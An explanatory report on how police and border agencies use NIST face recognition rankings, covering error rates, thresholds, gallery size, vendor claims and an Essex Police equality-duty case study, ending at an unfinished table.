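# How buyers use face recognition and AI model leaderboards, and why results differ in the field

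## How a face search is scored and what a leaderboard reports

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike each pair looks. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify strangers in pictures. Most organisations that buy it have no laboratory or large set of labelled faces to test it on, so they rely on someone else's test. The best known is the continuing test run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) since 2023 and the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) before that. Buyers of AI language models are in much the same position and rely on leaderboards.

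The NIST ranking is independent and free to read, as the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026) says in *Face Recognition*, a talk from June. He adds that the tests are neither a certification nor a procurement exercise, but buyers often treat them as something close to both. A NIST evaluation is "often seen as table stakes" for public and private contracts, according to Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms?*, and some contracts require one. Vendors advertise their results, as IDEMIA Public Security (2026) did in August 2026 when it announced "top performance" for its algorithm in NIST's latest one-to-many benchmark. A police force can learn something about the software from such an announcement, but how much it learns about results with its own cameras and photographs depends on what the score behind the ranking measured.

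### One search, step by step

Suppose a detective has a still from a shop camera and wants to identify the person in it. The still is the probe, and the stored photographs it is compared with, such as custody portraits, are the gallery. When police compare every face on a street camera with a gallery in real time, they call the gallery a watchlist.

The software first finds the face in the probe, straightens it and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. A neural network turns the resulting image into a template, a list of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person even if the light, angle or year differs. The software has already processed the gallery photographs the same way. A short piece of code compares two templates and returns a similarity score. The usual search, as the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes it, repeats that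 comparison for every entry in the gallery and sorts the results.

The search returns a ranked list. In an illustration from NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), Pat comes top with a score of 3.142, followed by Bob with 2.998, Ben with 1.602 and Zeke with 0.707. The system's owner sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. At 3.0 it reports only Pat, at 3.2 nobody, and at zero everyone, up to the list length the owner has chosen. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores or whether the face in the still is Pat's. If it is his, a threshold of 3.2 misses him, and if it belongs to someone the police have never photographed, a threshold of 3.0 gives the detective an innocent person as a match.

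Each developer picks its own scale for the score, which is not a percentage or a probability. The National Academies list some scales that run from 0 to 1, from 0 to 19,000 and from 2 to 3. Grother compares scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm from the vendor Paravision scored the pair 0.4118, a strong match, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC scored the same pair 0.562, a failed match, because about one in 500 pairs of different people would score that high. So a threshold copied from another system is meaningless unless the buyer uses the same software.

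### The error rates

One-to-one verification, used at passport gates, checks whether two images show the same person. One-to-many identification searches a gallery for the person in the probe image. Because that person may not be in the gallery, a search needs its own error rates.

- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of one-to-one comparisons of different people that the system wrongly calls a match.
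- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return a match.
- The false negative identification rate (FNIR), or miss rate, is the share of searches for people who are in the gallery that fail to return them.
- The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do return them, so it equals 1 − FNIR.

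FNIR is measured on searches for people who are in the gallery, and FPIR on searches for people who aren't. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC an FNIR of 0.15% at an FPIR of 0.001 and concludes that NEC's systems were right 99.85% of the time. The 99.85% figure applies only to searches for people who were in the gallery.

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The figures below come from NIST's 2019 report and are for searches of a gallery of 12 million people, with one recent mugshot of each person.

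| Setting | FPIR | Yitu-5: FNIR | Yitu-5: TPIR | Microsoft-4: FNIR | Microsoft-4: TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold; the top candidate must be the right one | 100% | 0.55% | 99.45% | 0.45% | 99.55% |
| Threshold that allows 1 false positive per 1,000 searches | 0.1% | 11.1% | 88.9% | 15.8% | 84.2% |

Yitu-5's low false positive rate comes with twenty times as many misses. Microsoft-4 does better than Yitu-5 without a threshold but worse with it. Both date from 2018, and the leading algorithms have improved a great deal since, but reducing false positives still increases misses because the scores of true and false pairs overlap. Ageing and bad pictures lower the scores of true pairs, while twins, siblings and lookalikes raise the scores of false ones. Identical twins account for about 0.4% of US births and today's algorithms cannot tell them apart, so beyond a certain point a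 higher threshold removes true matches while still returning twins.

Testers call the pair of error rates that a threshold produces an operating point. To rank algorithms, NIST holds the false positive rate constant and compares the misses, a rule it sets out for its iris recognition test and also follows on its face leaderboard. In April 2023, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, NIST measured one-to-many accuracy as the miss rate (FNIR) at the threshold where the false positive rate (FPIR) is 0.003, or three false positives per thousand searches for people who are not in the gallery. The algorithm ranked first is therefore the one with the fewest misses on one set of images, at a false positive rate that NIST chose. The threshold that produces 0.003 on NIST's gallery may not produce it on the buyer's.

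### What a bigger gallery does

Suppose the person in the still is not in the gallery. The search comes back clean only if every one of its N comparisons falls below the threshold. Each comparison does so with probability 1 − FMR, so if they are independent they all do with probability (1 − FMR)^N, which gives

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives this formula and a simpler approximation, FPIR ≈ N × FMR, which holds when FMR is much smaller than 1/N.

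With an FMR of one in a million, a watchlist of 2,000 people has an FPIR of 0.2%, so a camera that scans 10,000 people who are not on the list will raise about 20 false alerts. For a gallery of 12 million, multiplying the FMR by the gallery size gives 12, the average number of wrong people each search returns. The full formula gives an FPIR of 99.9994%, so almost every search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a false match. To bring the FPIR back to 0.2%, the owner would have to raise the threshold until the FMR fell to about one in six billion, which would cause more misses. In NIST's 2019 report, an FPIR of 0.25% on a gallery of 12 million people and 26.1 million images corresponded to one false match in roughly ten billion comparisons.

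The formula uses a single FMR for everybody, but the rate varies with age, sex and origin. To account for this, NIST's note multiplies the number of people in each gallery group by the FMR between that group and the group of the person in the probe, then adds the results. A gallery full of people who resemble that person in age, sex and origin will produce more false positives than an equally large gallery of people who don't.

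Grother said of the formula in Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* that "some developers do not implement 1:N search that way." According to NIST, most algorithms do, but a significant minority don't, and some of those adjust the scores so that FPIR stays constant as the gallery grows. Aware's *Comparison Scores*, the documentation for a commercial product, describes one such adjustment. For verification, a score of 4.0 in that product stands for an FMR of one in 10,000, so the score is minus the base-ten logarithm of the FMR. For a search, the software subtracts the logarithm of the gallery size, N, which leaves minus the logarithm of N × FMR. Since N × FMR is roughly the FPIR, the same threshold then gives roughly the same false positive rate in any gallery. If the logarithm of the gallery size is also base ten, a gallery of 12 million lowers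 every score by about 7 points, including the right person's, so weaker true matches fall below the threshold.

A buyer who has only a one-to-one FMR therefore cannot predict how a search will behave without knowing which design the vendor uses. If the buyer cannot find that out, someone has to measure the search's behavior.

### Identification and investigation

NIST calls a search "identification" when it uses a threshold and may return no match. A casino that checks its customers against a list of known cheats searches this way, and for nearly every customer the correct result is an empty list. In "investigation" mode, the owner sets the threshold to zero, and the system always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, for a person to review. Criminal investigators usually use this mode.

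Investigators have a good reason to search without a score threshold. NIST reported in 2019 that in at least 5% of images, the right person often ranks first but with a score too weak to tell from a false match. A threshold would hide those hits. The National Academies describe a badly blurred photograph that NIST searched against 12 million others. One algorithm ranked the right person 16th and another ranked them 42nd, so an officer with no other lead would want to see the list.

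Without a score threshold, the FPIR is 100%. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues, 2025) points out that any probe will return somebody as its closest match. When the person sought is not in the gallery, that match is wrong, and the leaderboard figure does not count the error. Suppose a force runs 1,000 searches, and in half of them the suspect has never had a custody photograph taken. With the 0.55% miss rate from the table, the system ranks the right person first in about 497 of the 500 searches where the suspect is in the gallery. It ranks a stranger first in all of the other 500. An algorithm with a 99.45% success rate on the leaderboard therefore returns a wrong top candidate in about half of these searches. A threshold might have rejected some of the strangers because of their low scores.

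That leaves the reviewer as the only safeguard. The National Academies calculate the risk with the same binomial method they use for gallery size. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching faces, the chance of accepting at least one in a list of 50 is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. An error rate of 1% is good for a person. In a 2017 test, 57 trained forensic examiners had three months to judge 20 pairs of fair-quality frontal photographs, and only 7 of them got every pair right.

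Some systems sit between the two modes. In Grother's account of Clearview AI, whose search tool police forces use, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing. The user can then lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8.

Bhatta and colleagues looked for a better signal than the score of whether the top candidate is the person in the probe. Police galleries often hold several photographs of the same person. If the top candidate is the right person, their other photographs should also rank near the top, whereas a stranger who ranked first because of a similar beard or similar lighting should have other photographs far down the list. In a first experiment with mugshot-quality probes, when the candidate's second photograph ranked second, the chance that the person was truly in the gallery was about 85%. The full method feeds the ranks of three further photographs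 of the candidate into a small neural network. It still worked on blurred and low-resolution probes with modern algorithms, though not with an older one. The idea is promising, but it needs four photographs of the candidate in the gallery, and the experiments used research collections rather than a working police system.

### Technology, scenario and operational evaluation

The kind of test determines which of these failures it can expose. ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds.

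A technology evaluation, such as NIST's ranking, runs algorithms on stored images. Every algorithm gets the same images, so the comparison is fair and anyone who has them can repeat it. It leaves out the camera, the lighting, the behaviour of the people in front of the lens and the officer at the screen. NIST's 2019 report explicitly excluded recognition in video, the accuracy of human reviewers and live systems such as border gates.

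A scenario evaluation tests a whole system, including the camera, in a staged setting with volunteers. The US Department of Homeland Security runs such tests at a site in Maryland. In 2022, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, 575 volunteers walked in small groups past four camera systems, and ten matching algorithms processed the pictures. For groups of two, the best of the 40 combinations identified 97.4% of people, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. The cameras caused about 97% of the errors and the algorithms 3%, so a buyer relying on an algorithm ranking would have missed the main source of error in this test. The volunteers had agreed to take part and had no reason to look away from the lens or wear a cap, so the results are a poor guide to how the systems would perform on a crowd of people who have not agreed to take part.

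An operational evaluation measures the system in real use, with the real gallery, staff and public. It comes closest to what the buyer wants to know, but it is the hardest to do well. The police can count false alerts because they stop the person and check who it is. Nobody knows how many wanted people walked past undetected, so the police can't count misses unless testers put volunteers on the watchlist and send them past the cameras. A result from one site may not hold at another. The Bipartisan Policy Center found no independent body that carries out and publishes such tests across a range of deployments. Some vendors and customers run their own tests but often keep the results private.

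### From "ranked first" to "will work here"

A buyer who goes from the first statement to the second needs all of the following to be true.

1. The product on offer contains the algorithm that NIST ranked. The entries in the 2019 report were prototypes from vendors' research laboratories, and the version matters a lot: the entry NEC sent in June 2018 put the wrong person on top, or missed, in 3.20% of searches for people in the gallery, and one it sent that October did so in 0.31%.
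2. The ranking used the mode that the buyer will use. Microsoft-4 and Yitu-5 swapped places when NIST added a threshold.
3. The buyer's pictures resemble the test pictures. In 2019, at an FPIR of 0.01, NEC-3 had the lowest miss rate on mugshots of the eight algorithms NIST set side by side, 0.4%. On uncontrolled photographs from the internet it missed 38.0%, the second-highest figure of the eight.
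4. The buyer's gallery resembles the test gallery, both in size and in who is in it.
5. The threshold on the installed system gives the error rates that the buyer read about. Nobody can know this from a threshold that belongs to other software, or from a one-to-one FMR alone.
6. Whoever acts on a match has the time and the skill to catch a wrong one, and knows that the person they are looking for may not be in the gallery at all.

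## NIST's face recognition rankings and the claims made from them

NIST has run its face recognition tests continuously since February 2017, and developers from any country may enter. By October 2026, the one-to-one table listed 451 developers. The first reason a buyer may not get what the table describes is that developers usually submit less than a complete product for testing.

### From a compiled library to a row in the table

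A developer sends NIST a compiled library, which is code that other programs can run but people can't easily read. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) requires the library to be stable and follow the test plan, but it "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available". A vendor can therefore enter a model that none of its customers has, and a university that sells nothing can also take part. NIST accepts no anonymous entries and publishes every result under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives the library. Some chatbot leaderboards are less strict, and developers have tested private entries on them before choosing one to publish.

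*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) sets out a fixed order for testing. NIST first runs the developer's software library on sample photographs that the developer has also run, and checks that the templates and scores are identical. It then times the software and sends it back if it is too slow. Next, NIST runs the full evaluation on a cluster of Linux computers and produces the report. The software may use only the computer's main memory. If NIST detects the software trying to open a file or reach a server, it stops all of the developer's tests and deletes the developer's reports.

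NIST also prohibits the software from learning from its photographs, because customers nearly always use an algorithm as it arrives, without training it on their own pictures. The test departs from ordinary practice by requiring a template for every image, even when the software can't find a face in it. A product at a police station might reject a bad picture and ask for a better one, but a buyer can't learn from the ranking whether it does.

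NIST never releases the test photographs, so developers can't train on them. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page where the Lithuanian vendor Neurotechnology comments on NIST's results, describes the main sets. The mugshots show more than a million adults in the United States, face-on and in controlled conditions. The visa photographs show more than 100,000 people from over 100 countries, and some are digital copies of paper prints. Officers take the border pictures with a webcam, often in a hurry and sometimes against strong light. The eyes in those pictures are 38 pixels apart on average, compared with 113 in the mugshots. Unattended machines take the kiosk pictures. Many travellers in them are looking down, some faces are partly out of the frame, and some pictures show other people in the background.

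All these people knew they were in front of a camera. In March 2023 the one-to-one tests also included a "wild" set of press-style photographs, whose subjects weren't trying to face the camera, and the best algorithm failed to match 2.93% of its true pairs. The six scenarios of October 2026 don't include that set. Its photographs were the closest to the stills a detective gets from a shop camera, although NIST has a separate test for faces in video.

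NIST allows developers one entry every four calendar months, according to its web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), last updated in April 2025. Grother and his colleagues say the limit is meant to save computing time and to restrict how fast developers can tune their software to the test data. It slows tuning but can't prevent it. Neurotechnology's current entry is numbered 021, and a developer who submits up to three times a year for nine years can learn a good deal about which changes lower its error rates on NIST's photographs without seeing any of them.

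Older algorithms drop out of NIST's results table. Under the 2019 rules, NIST normally tests only a developer's two latest algorithms on any new set of photographs, even if an earlier one was more accurate. By March 2023 it had tested 728 one-to-one algorithms, but its results table covered 396. A police force whose software is a few years old may not find it in the current table.

The one-to-many test is harder to enter than the one-to-one test because developers must first show high accuracy in one-to-one verification (NIST, 2019). In October 2026 NIST tightened this requirement by setting a new minimum standard for newcomers on the one-to-one tests (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). The change should keep weak newcomers out of the table. It will also make claims such as "in the top 4% of entries" hard to compare across years,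 because the lower-ranked entries will be stronger.

Anyone who reuses NIST's results must add a notice that the results "do not constitute an endorsement" by NIST of any system, product, service or company. The Slovak vendor Innovatrics printed a version of this notice under its chart of July 2025 results. The text of IDEMIA Public Security's August 2026 announcement does not include one.

### Why a customer does not inherit NIST's false positive rate

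NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm so that all of them have the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) in the one-to-many table. Suppose it runs 100,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery and records the highest score from each search. To get an FPIR of 0.003, it sets the threshold at the score that only 300 of those searches exceed. It then searches for people who are in the gallery and counts how often the correct match scores below the threshold.

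NIST sets the threshold itself, which makes the comparison between algorithms fair because a developer can't lower its miss rate simply by choosing a lenient one. But NIST does this after seeing the scores, and it knows who is in the gallery. A customer has to choose a threshold beforehand and usually keeps it while the gallery grows, the cameras change and different people walk past.

Even when a customer stays with one vendor, an upgrade can make the old threshold wrong. NIST's fingerprint test also compares misses at a fixed FPIR. To keep false positives to one search in a thousand, one Innovatrics entry needed a threshold of 2,422,541 and the company's next entry needed 0.916, according to Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST's FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark*. A customer who upgraded from the first to the second and kept the old threshold would probably get no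 matches, and nobody would find the mistake until someone searched for a person known to be in the database.

The fixed rate is also an average over the people in the test. In his June 2026 talk, Grother showed a one-to-many algorithm with its threshold set for an FPIR of 0.2%, or one search in 500. For people who were not in the gallery, one search in 16 returned a false match for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for East European men. Another of his charts shows one-to-one comparisons of men aged 20 to 35 at a single threshold, with false match rates from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) found such gaps again in the latest results in September 2026.

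Two police forces can buy the same algorithm, set the same threshold and get different numbers of false alerts, because one serves a town with a large Vietnamese community and the other doesn't. NIST publishes a report card for each algorithm. Since 2024 the cards have included charts showing how a low threshold shortens the list of candidates that a person must review, according to ID Tech Wire. A buyer can use a card to choose a starting threshold, but it still has to count the false alerts on its own pictures.

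### How the order changes with the pictures

For one-to-one tests, NIST reports the false non-match rate, which is how often the software fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST fixes the false match rate at one in 100,000 or one in a million and pairs strangers only with others of the same sex, which makes the test harder than random pairing would. Neurotechnology took the following false non-match rates from NIST's table on October 19, 2026.

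| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best developer | Neurotechnology | Median developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.23% | 0.61% |
| Visa with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| Visa with border, head turned 45 degrees or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 0.96% | 3.85% |
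| Border with border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 0.35% | 4.70% |
| Border with kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 3.78% | 13.17% |

Out of 10,000 pairs of mugshots showing the same person, the best algorithm misses 20 and Neurotechnology's misses 22. Half the developers have algorithms that miss 44 or fewer. No detective would notice the difference between 20 and 22 misses, and few would notice 44. The type of photo matters far more. With kiosk photos, at the same false match rate, the best algorithm misses 334 pairs in 10,000, about 17 times as many as with mugshots.

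Developers' error rates also differ more on harder pictures. On border photographs, the median developer misses 17 times as many pairs as the best one. Neurotechnology is close behind the leader on ordinary visa-to-border pairs, but misses four times as many pairs as the leader when the head is turned by 45 degrees or more. A buyer can treat the two as equals for an e-gate that photographs people face-on, but not for a camera mounted to one side of a corridor.

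The leading algorithms have little room left to improve on the easy image sets. Between March 2023 and October 2026, the best result on mugshots went from 0.21% to 0.20%, and on mugshots taken at least 12 years apart it stayed at 0.19%. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, August 2026) reported that gaps between vendors were narrowing in the one-to-many test too, and that vendors were now competing on profile photographs and on how well their software works at scale.

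With margins this thin, mistakes in the test data matter. Grother lists wrong labels, where the same person appears under two identities, among the reasons supposed strangers get high scores. NIST (2021) had to correct for problem images, mostly profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on the wall behind the person. The correction lowered every algorithm's miss rate and changed one finding, so that galleries with a recent photograph of each person now gave better accuracy than galleries that combined all of a person's photographs. Anyone who compares figures from before and after the correction will see an improvement that came from the test data and not from developers' work.

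The one-to-many test gives several winners at once. In NIST's February 2023 update, four developers shared the first places that Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* listed:

- IDEMIA led on mugshots with a gallery of 12 million, where it found the right person in 99.88% of searches.
- SenseTime led on mugshots with a gallery of a different size, and on webcam pictures searched against mugshots.
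- CloudWalk led on profile photographs, on visa photographs compared with border and kiosk pictures, and on border pictures taken ten or more years apart.
- NEC led on mugshots taken 12 or more years apart.

The "best" algorithm that month would have been different for a police force with a small custody database, a force with a national one, and a border agency. Switching from identification with a threshold to investigation without one can also change the rankings, as it did for Microsoft and Yitu in 2018. Innovatrics reported a smaller difference, with one of its algorithms entering the top ten for border control and ranking between 8th and 20th in the other scenarios, out of more than 150 vendors.

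### What the vendors claim

IDEMIA Public Security announced on August 13, 2026 that its algorithm ranked first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios. It listed all the mugshot types, including the gallery of 12 million, and visa-to-border identification, where it said errors had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. How many errors that removes depends on the 2025 error rate. If the 2025 entry had missed 0.5% of travellers, for example, a 40% cut would leave 0.3%, or two fewer misses per thousand searches.

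In the same announcement, the company also places its algorithm in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives and concludes that customers can be confident of complying with the world's most demanding AI regulations. NIST measured error rates, including error rates by group, but did not assess compliance with any law.

The top-ranked algorithm also changes often. IDEMIA led on the largest mugshot gallery in February 2023. In June 2025 its algorithm was in the top ten across the mugshot and visa sets, according to Biometric Update's *New NIST FRTE evaluations see strong showing from Idemia on mugshots*. In August 2026 it was first in most scenarios, and about a month later a newcomer ranked near the top. There could be several leaders during a nine-month tender, while most of the systems on offer hardly change.

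ROC (2025), a Denver company formerly called Rank One Computing, presented itself in September 2025 as the top-ranked American vendor in the NIST ranking. It reported the second-lowest error rate on profile photographs and the fastest search of any vendor, 1.45 seconds for a database of 12 million. The chart beside those claims compares ROC only with Western vendors. In an earlier announcement, ROC had also compared itself with Western vendors, reporting that it ranked second in average error "among Western providers".

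Chinese developers hold many of the top places, so the best American algorithm can be well down the full table. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported that seven of the ten best entries on the overall leaderboard in 2020 came from China. The narrower ranking may still be the more useful one for an American police force that cannot or will not buy from a Chinese company, as long as its reader notices which competitors ROC left out.

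Other vendors also narrow the field. Innovatrics compared itself in July 2025 with "selected" suppliers of complete identification systems. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* put the company in the top 4% of 341 entries on frontal and profile mugshots in March 2023, and claimed the best results once template size was taken into account. Small templates save storage and speed up searches, so that is the right comparison for some buyers. But with enough image sets, gallery sizes, regions and technical limits to choose from, many companies can truthfully claim to be first at something.

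In September 2026 the newcomer was TrueSight Laboratories. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*, called it a "mystery American developer" that had made a strong entry on the one-to-many leaderboard after an impressive start in the one-to-one test. Its success is an argument for NIST's practice of letting companies enter without an established reputation and testing everyone's code on the same photographs.

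NIST's table can mislead buyers who use it as a list of suppliers. To take part, a developer needs a signed agreement, an email address at its own organisation and a "non-trivial web presence". NIST doesn't ask whether the company has customers, a finished product, or staff to help when the system fails at night. A high rank is good evidence that TrueSight can build an accurate algorithm, but a police force would have to check everything else itself.

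### How the ranking gets into contracts

Vendors encourage buyers to insist on a NIST result. In 2020 Rank One's chief executive, Brendan Klare, said that several prominent competitors had not entered the verification test for at least three years, and the company told buyers to avoid them. Rank One clearly stood to gain from this advice, but it was reasonable, because a 2017 result is weak evidence of how software sold in 2020 performs.

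The Major Cities Chiefs Association, whose members lead the largest police forces in the United States and Canada, also included NIST's evaluations in its 2021 guidance on face recognition. For a chief with no laboratory to test the software, the evaluations are a reasonable starting point and a better one than a vendor's brochure.

Fingerprint matching shows how contracts can keep relying on a test after its results are out of date. NIST ran its large fingerprint identification test in 2012 and did not repeat it until September 2025, under a new name. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* reported only two entrants at first, Tech5 and Innovatrics. By one vendor's account, tenders were still relying on the 2012 results. IDEMIA says its fingerprint accuracy improved five to ten times between the two tests, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia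 PS hails progress of fingerprint biometrics at scale*. If that is roughly right, tenders that used the 2012 figures were comparing products that vendors had long since replaced.

In face recognition, by contrast, NIST's results are new and the customer's software may be old. Grother uses Rank One's entries from 2017 to 2026 to show how much algorithms have improved, and he names continuing to use an old algorithm as the main risk. He recommends contracts that let a customer move to newer versions. A clause that only requires the vendor to have ranked well on the day of signing won't give the customer that right. The buyer would do better to require the vendor to name the exact version NIST tested, deliver that version, and offer later ones during the contract, with a new threshold for each.

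FaceFirst, an American company that sold face recognition to police and shops, advertised an accuracy rate of 95%. The figure came from an old test of an algorithm that another company supplied to it. But in its contract with the San Diego Association of Governments, FaceFirst disclaimed responsibility for the system's accuracy. Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology pointed out the mismatch in its 2016 report *The Perpetual Line-Up*.

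A vendor can reasonably refuse a guarantee because it doesn't control the customer's cameras, the age of the photographs in the gallery or the threshold an officer sets. The advertised 95% also depends on those things, which makes it nearly useless. A police force could ask the vendor to state the test, date, software version and type of photograph behind the figure. It could then write into the contract a trial on its own pictures, with the right to withdraw.

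### What NIST set out to measure

NIST has not claimed that its tests replace a buyer's own evaluation. Grother says that the tests measure both how well an algorithm performs and how it compares with others. His diagram of a working system shows the scene, the camera, the algorithm, the list of candidates and the person who reviews it, with a note beside the algorithm that accuracy varies and the buyer should beware. NIST's *FRIF TE Exemplar One-to-Many (FRIF TE E1N)* (2024) likewise says that its fingerprint evaluation tests the algorithms at the core of an identification system, "not the system itself".

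Within those limits, NIST can do what no vendor or police force could do alone, which is to run hundreds of competing algorithms on millions of mugshots and border photographs. NIST called its 2018 one-to-many study the largest public and independent evaluation of face recognition up to then. The scale lets NIST find weaknesses that a pilot in one police station would miss. For example, Grother gives results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm on a gallery of 1.6 million travellers. When the gallery photograph showed a young teenager and the search came ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It was most accurate for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. A police force that investigates missing children would learn more from these results by age than from the overall rank.

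Grother also tested ten leading algorithms on himself by adding his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searching it in 2026. They ranked him first, with a high score, even when the search photograph was in shadow, showed his head tilted by 55 degrees or showed him in full profile. But most or all of them failed on a few pictures. One search did not return him among the first 50 candidates, and in another only a Chinese algorithm found him, in 15th place. He concludes that a search will succeed if the customer uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, the photograph there is not too old, and the image has not been manipulated and has only limited quality problems. The customer controls most of these conditions, and the developer controls only one.

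### Cameras, products and cloud services

NIST does not test most of what a police force installs. Its test accepts only Linux libraries, and Grother and his colleagues expect companies to separate their core code from products such as door controls or programs with a graphical interface. The ranking therefore leaves out the camera, the officer, the software that finds faces in the footage and the product's default threshold. Several companies may use the same algorithm in their products with different settings. Corsight, for instance, has entries in NIST's tables, and Essex Police uses its algorithm in a system for scanning crowds.

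NIST's test does not cover cloud services, in which the customer sends a photograph over the internet and the provider's computers do the matching. The software NIST tests may not contact a server, so a provider can enter its algorithm only by submitting it as a software library. Nobody outside the company can check that the library and the service run the same model.

NIST's table doesn't show how products perform as customers buy them, with the vendor's own settings. Two tests have tried to fill this gap. IPVM, an American research company that tests surveillance equipment, ranked face recognition products in 2023, and in 2025 testers compared five cloud services.

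Product tests lack some of NIST's advantages. To measure a cloud service, a tester has to send the provider the test photographs, and then can't be sure that later versions haven't learned from them. The provider can also replace its model the day after the test without telling anybody, whereas NIST's figures apply to one fixed library. And a private tester is unlikely to have millions of photographs of people whose identities it can confirm, which makes very low false positive rates hard to measure. In 1,000 searches for people who are not in the gallery, an FPIR of 0.003 amounts to three searches that return a false match. The two kinds of test work best together for a buyer, who can use NIST's table to draw up a shortlist and a product test to find out how the installed system affects the algorithm's performance.

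## Essex Police: a supplier's test results as purchasing evidence

When Essex Police, the force for a county east of London, bought live facial recognition in 2024, it had NIST results for the algorithm but no independent test of the product. Digital Barriers supplied the system, which runs on software from the Israeli company Corsight. Cameras film people walking past a police van, and the software compares each face with a watchlist that the force draws up for each deployment. The watchlists have averaged about 2,000 people.

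Essex Police bought the system and ran acceptance tests between January and July 2024, and has used it on the street since that August. British forces usually write an equality impact assessment for such a policy, recording how it might affect people of different races, sexes and ages. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, lists nine pieces of evidence in the Essex assessment (Jennings, 2026, *Equality impact assessment*). His list begins with two sets of 2022 results for Corsight's algorithm, one from NIST and one from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and he marks both as "provided by supplier during procurement". Most of the other evidence came after the first deployments, including tests by Cambridge University and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which tests face recognition for the British police.

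The force also tried out the system itself for two days in July 2024, using officers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. At a threshold of 0.45, the software raised no false alerts. Jennings concludes that 0.45 was safe, though the force chose a stricter 0.55 (which he usually writes as 55) for the street. He doesn't say how many officers took part, which matters because if 100 people walk past without a false alert, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 300 false alerts for every 10,000 passers-by. Computer Weekly reported that in January 2025 the force told the campaign group Big Brother Watch it had done no "formal or detailed" testing of its own.

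### The duty to find out

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires every public body to consider how its policies bear on discrimination, equality of opportunity and relations between different groups. The leading case on how this duty applies to face recognition is Cardiff resident Ed Bridges's challenge to South Wales Police, whose cameras had scanned him twice, once at a protest. He lost in 2019 and won on appeal in August 2020. The Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful because the law didn't sufficiently regulate the intrusion on his privacy, the force's data protection assessment was inadequate, and the force had failed in its equality duty.

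The Law Gazette reported that the court found South Wales Police had not done enough under the equality duty to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias. In a talk titled *Bridges v South Wales Police*, Goulding (2021), a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty, said the complaint was that the force had no access to the manufacturer's information and that nobody had tested the software properly. The court answered that a public authority can't satisfy the duty by pointing to a lack of evidence.

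The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* sets out what the duty requires. A public body must carry it out with rigour and an open mind, and "it is not a question of ticking boxes". The body can't delegate the duty, which continues after the decision. If the body lacks material it needs, it must obtain that material. Once it has rigorously considered the equality effects, it may decide how much weight to give them.

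The duty concerns how a force decides, so a force can breach it even if its software later proves fair. According to *PSED* (Goudie, 2020), a barrister's note on the judgment, the court cared about process because good processes tend to lead to better decisions and make public authorities accountable whatever the outcome. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, treat the case as a ruling on whether the government or the person affected has to test a government algorithm for discrimination, which Bridges could not have done himself.

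Essex Police did more than South Wales Police had done, because it asked its supplier for independent test results and got some. The principles above allow a force to rely on someone else's test, and no British force could repeat NIST's work. But because a force can't delegate the duty, it has to understand the results well enough to judge them, and the main number in the Essex assessment suggests that nobody at Essex Police did.

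### Where 0.0006 comes from

Big Brother Watch obtained an earlier version of the assessment under freedom of information law. In that version, Corsight's algorithm had a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which was, "according to the supplier", the lowest of any that NIST had tested. Computer Weekly couldn't find the number on NIST's website, and Corsight did not give a source when the publication asked for one. In the 2026 version, Jennings sets out the arithmetic, starting from four false match rates (FMR) for an algorithm called Corsight_003. The last column below is calculated from those rates, using the gallery-size formula and a watchlist of 2,000.

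| Group | FMR | One false match in | Passers-by wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
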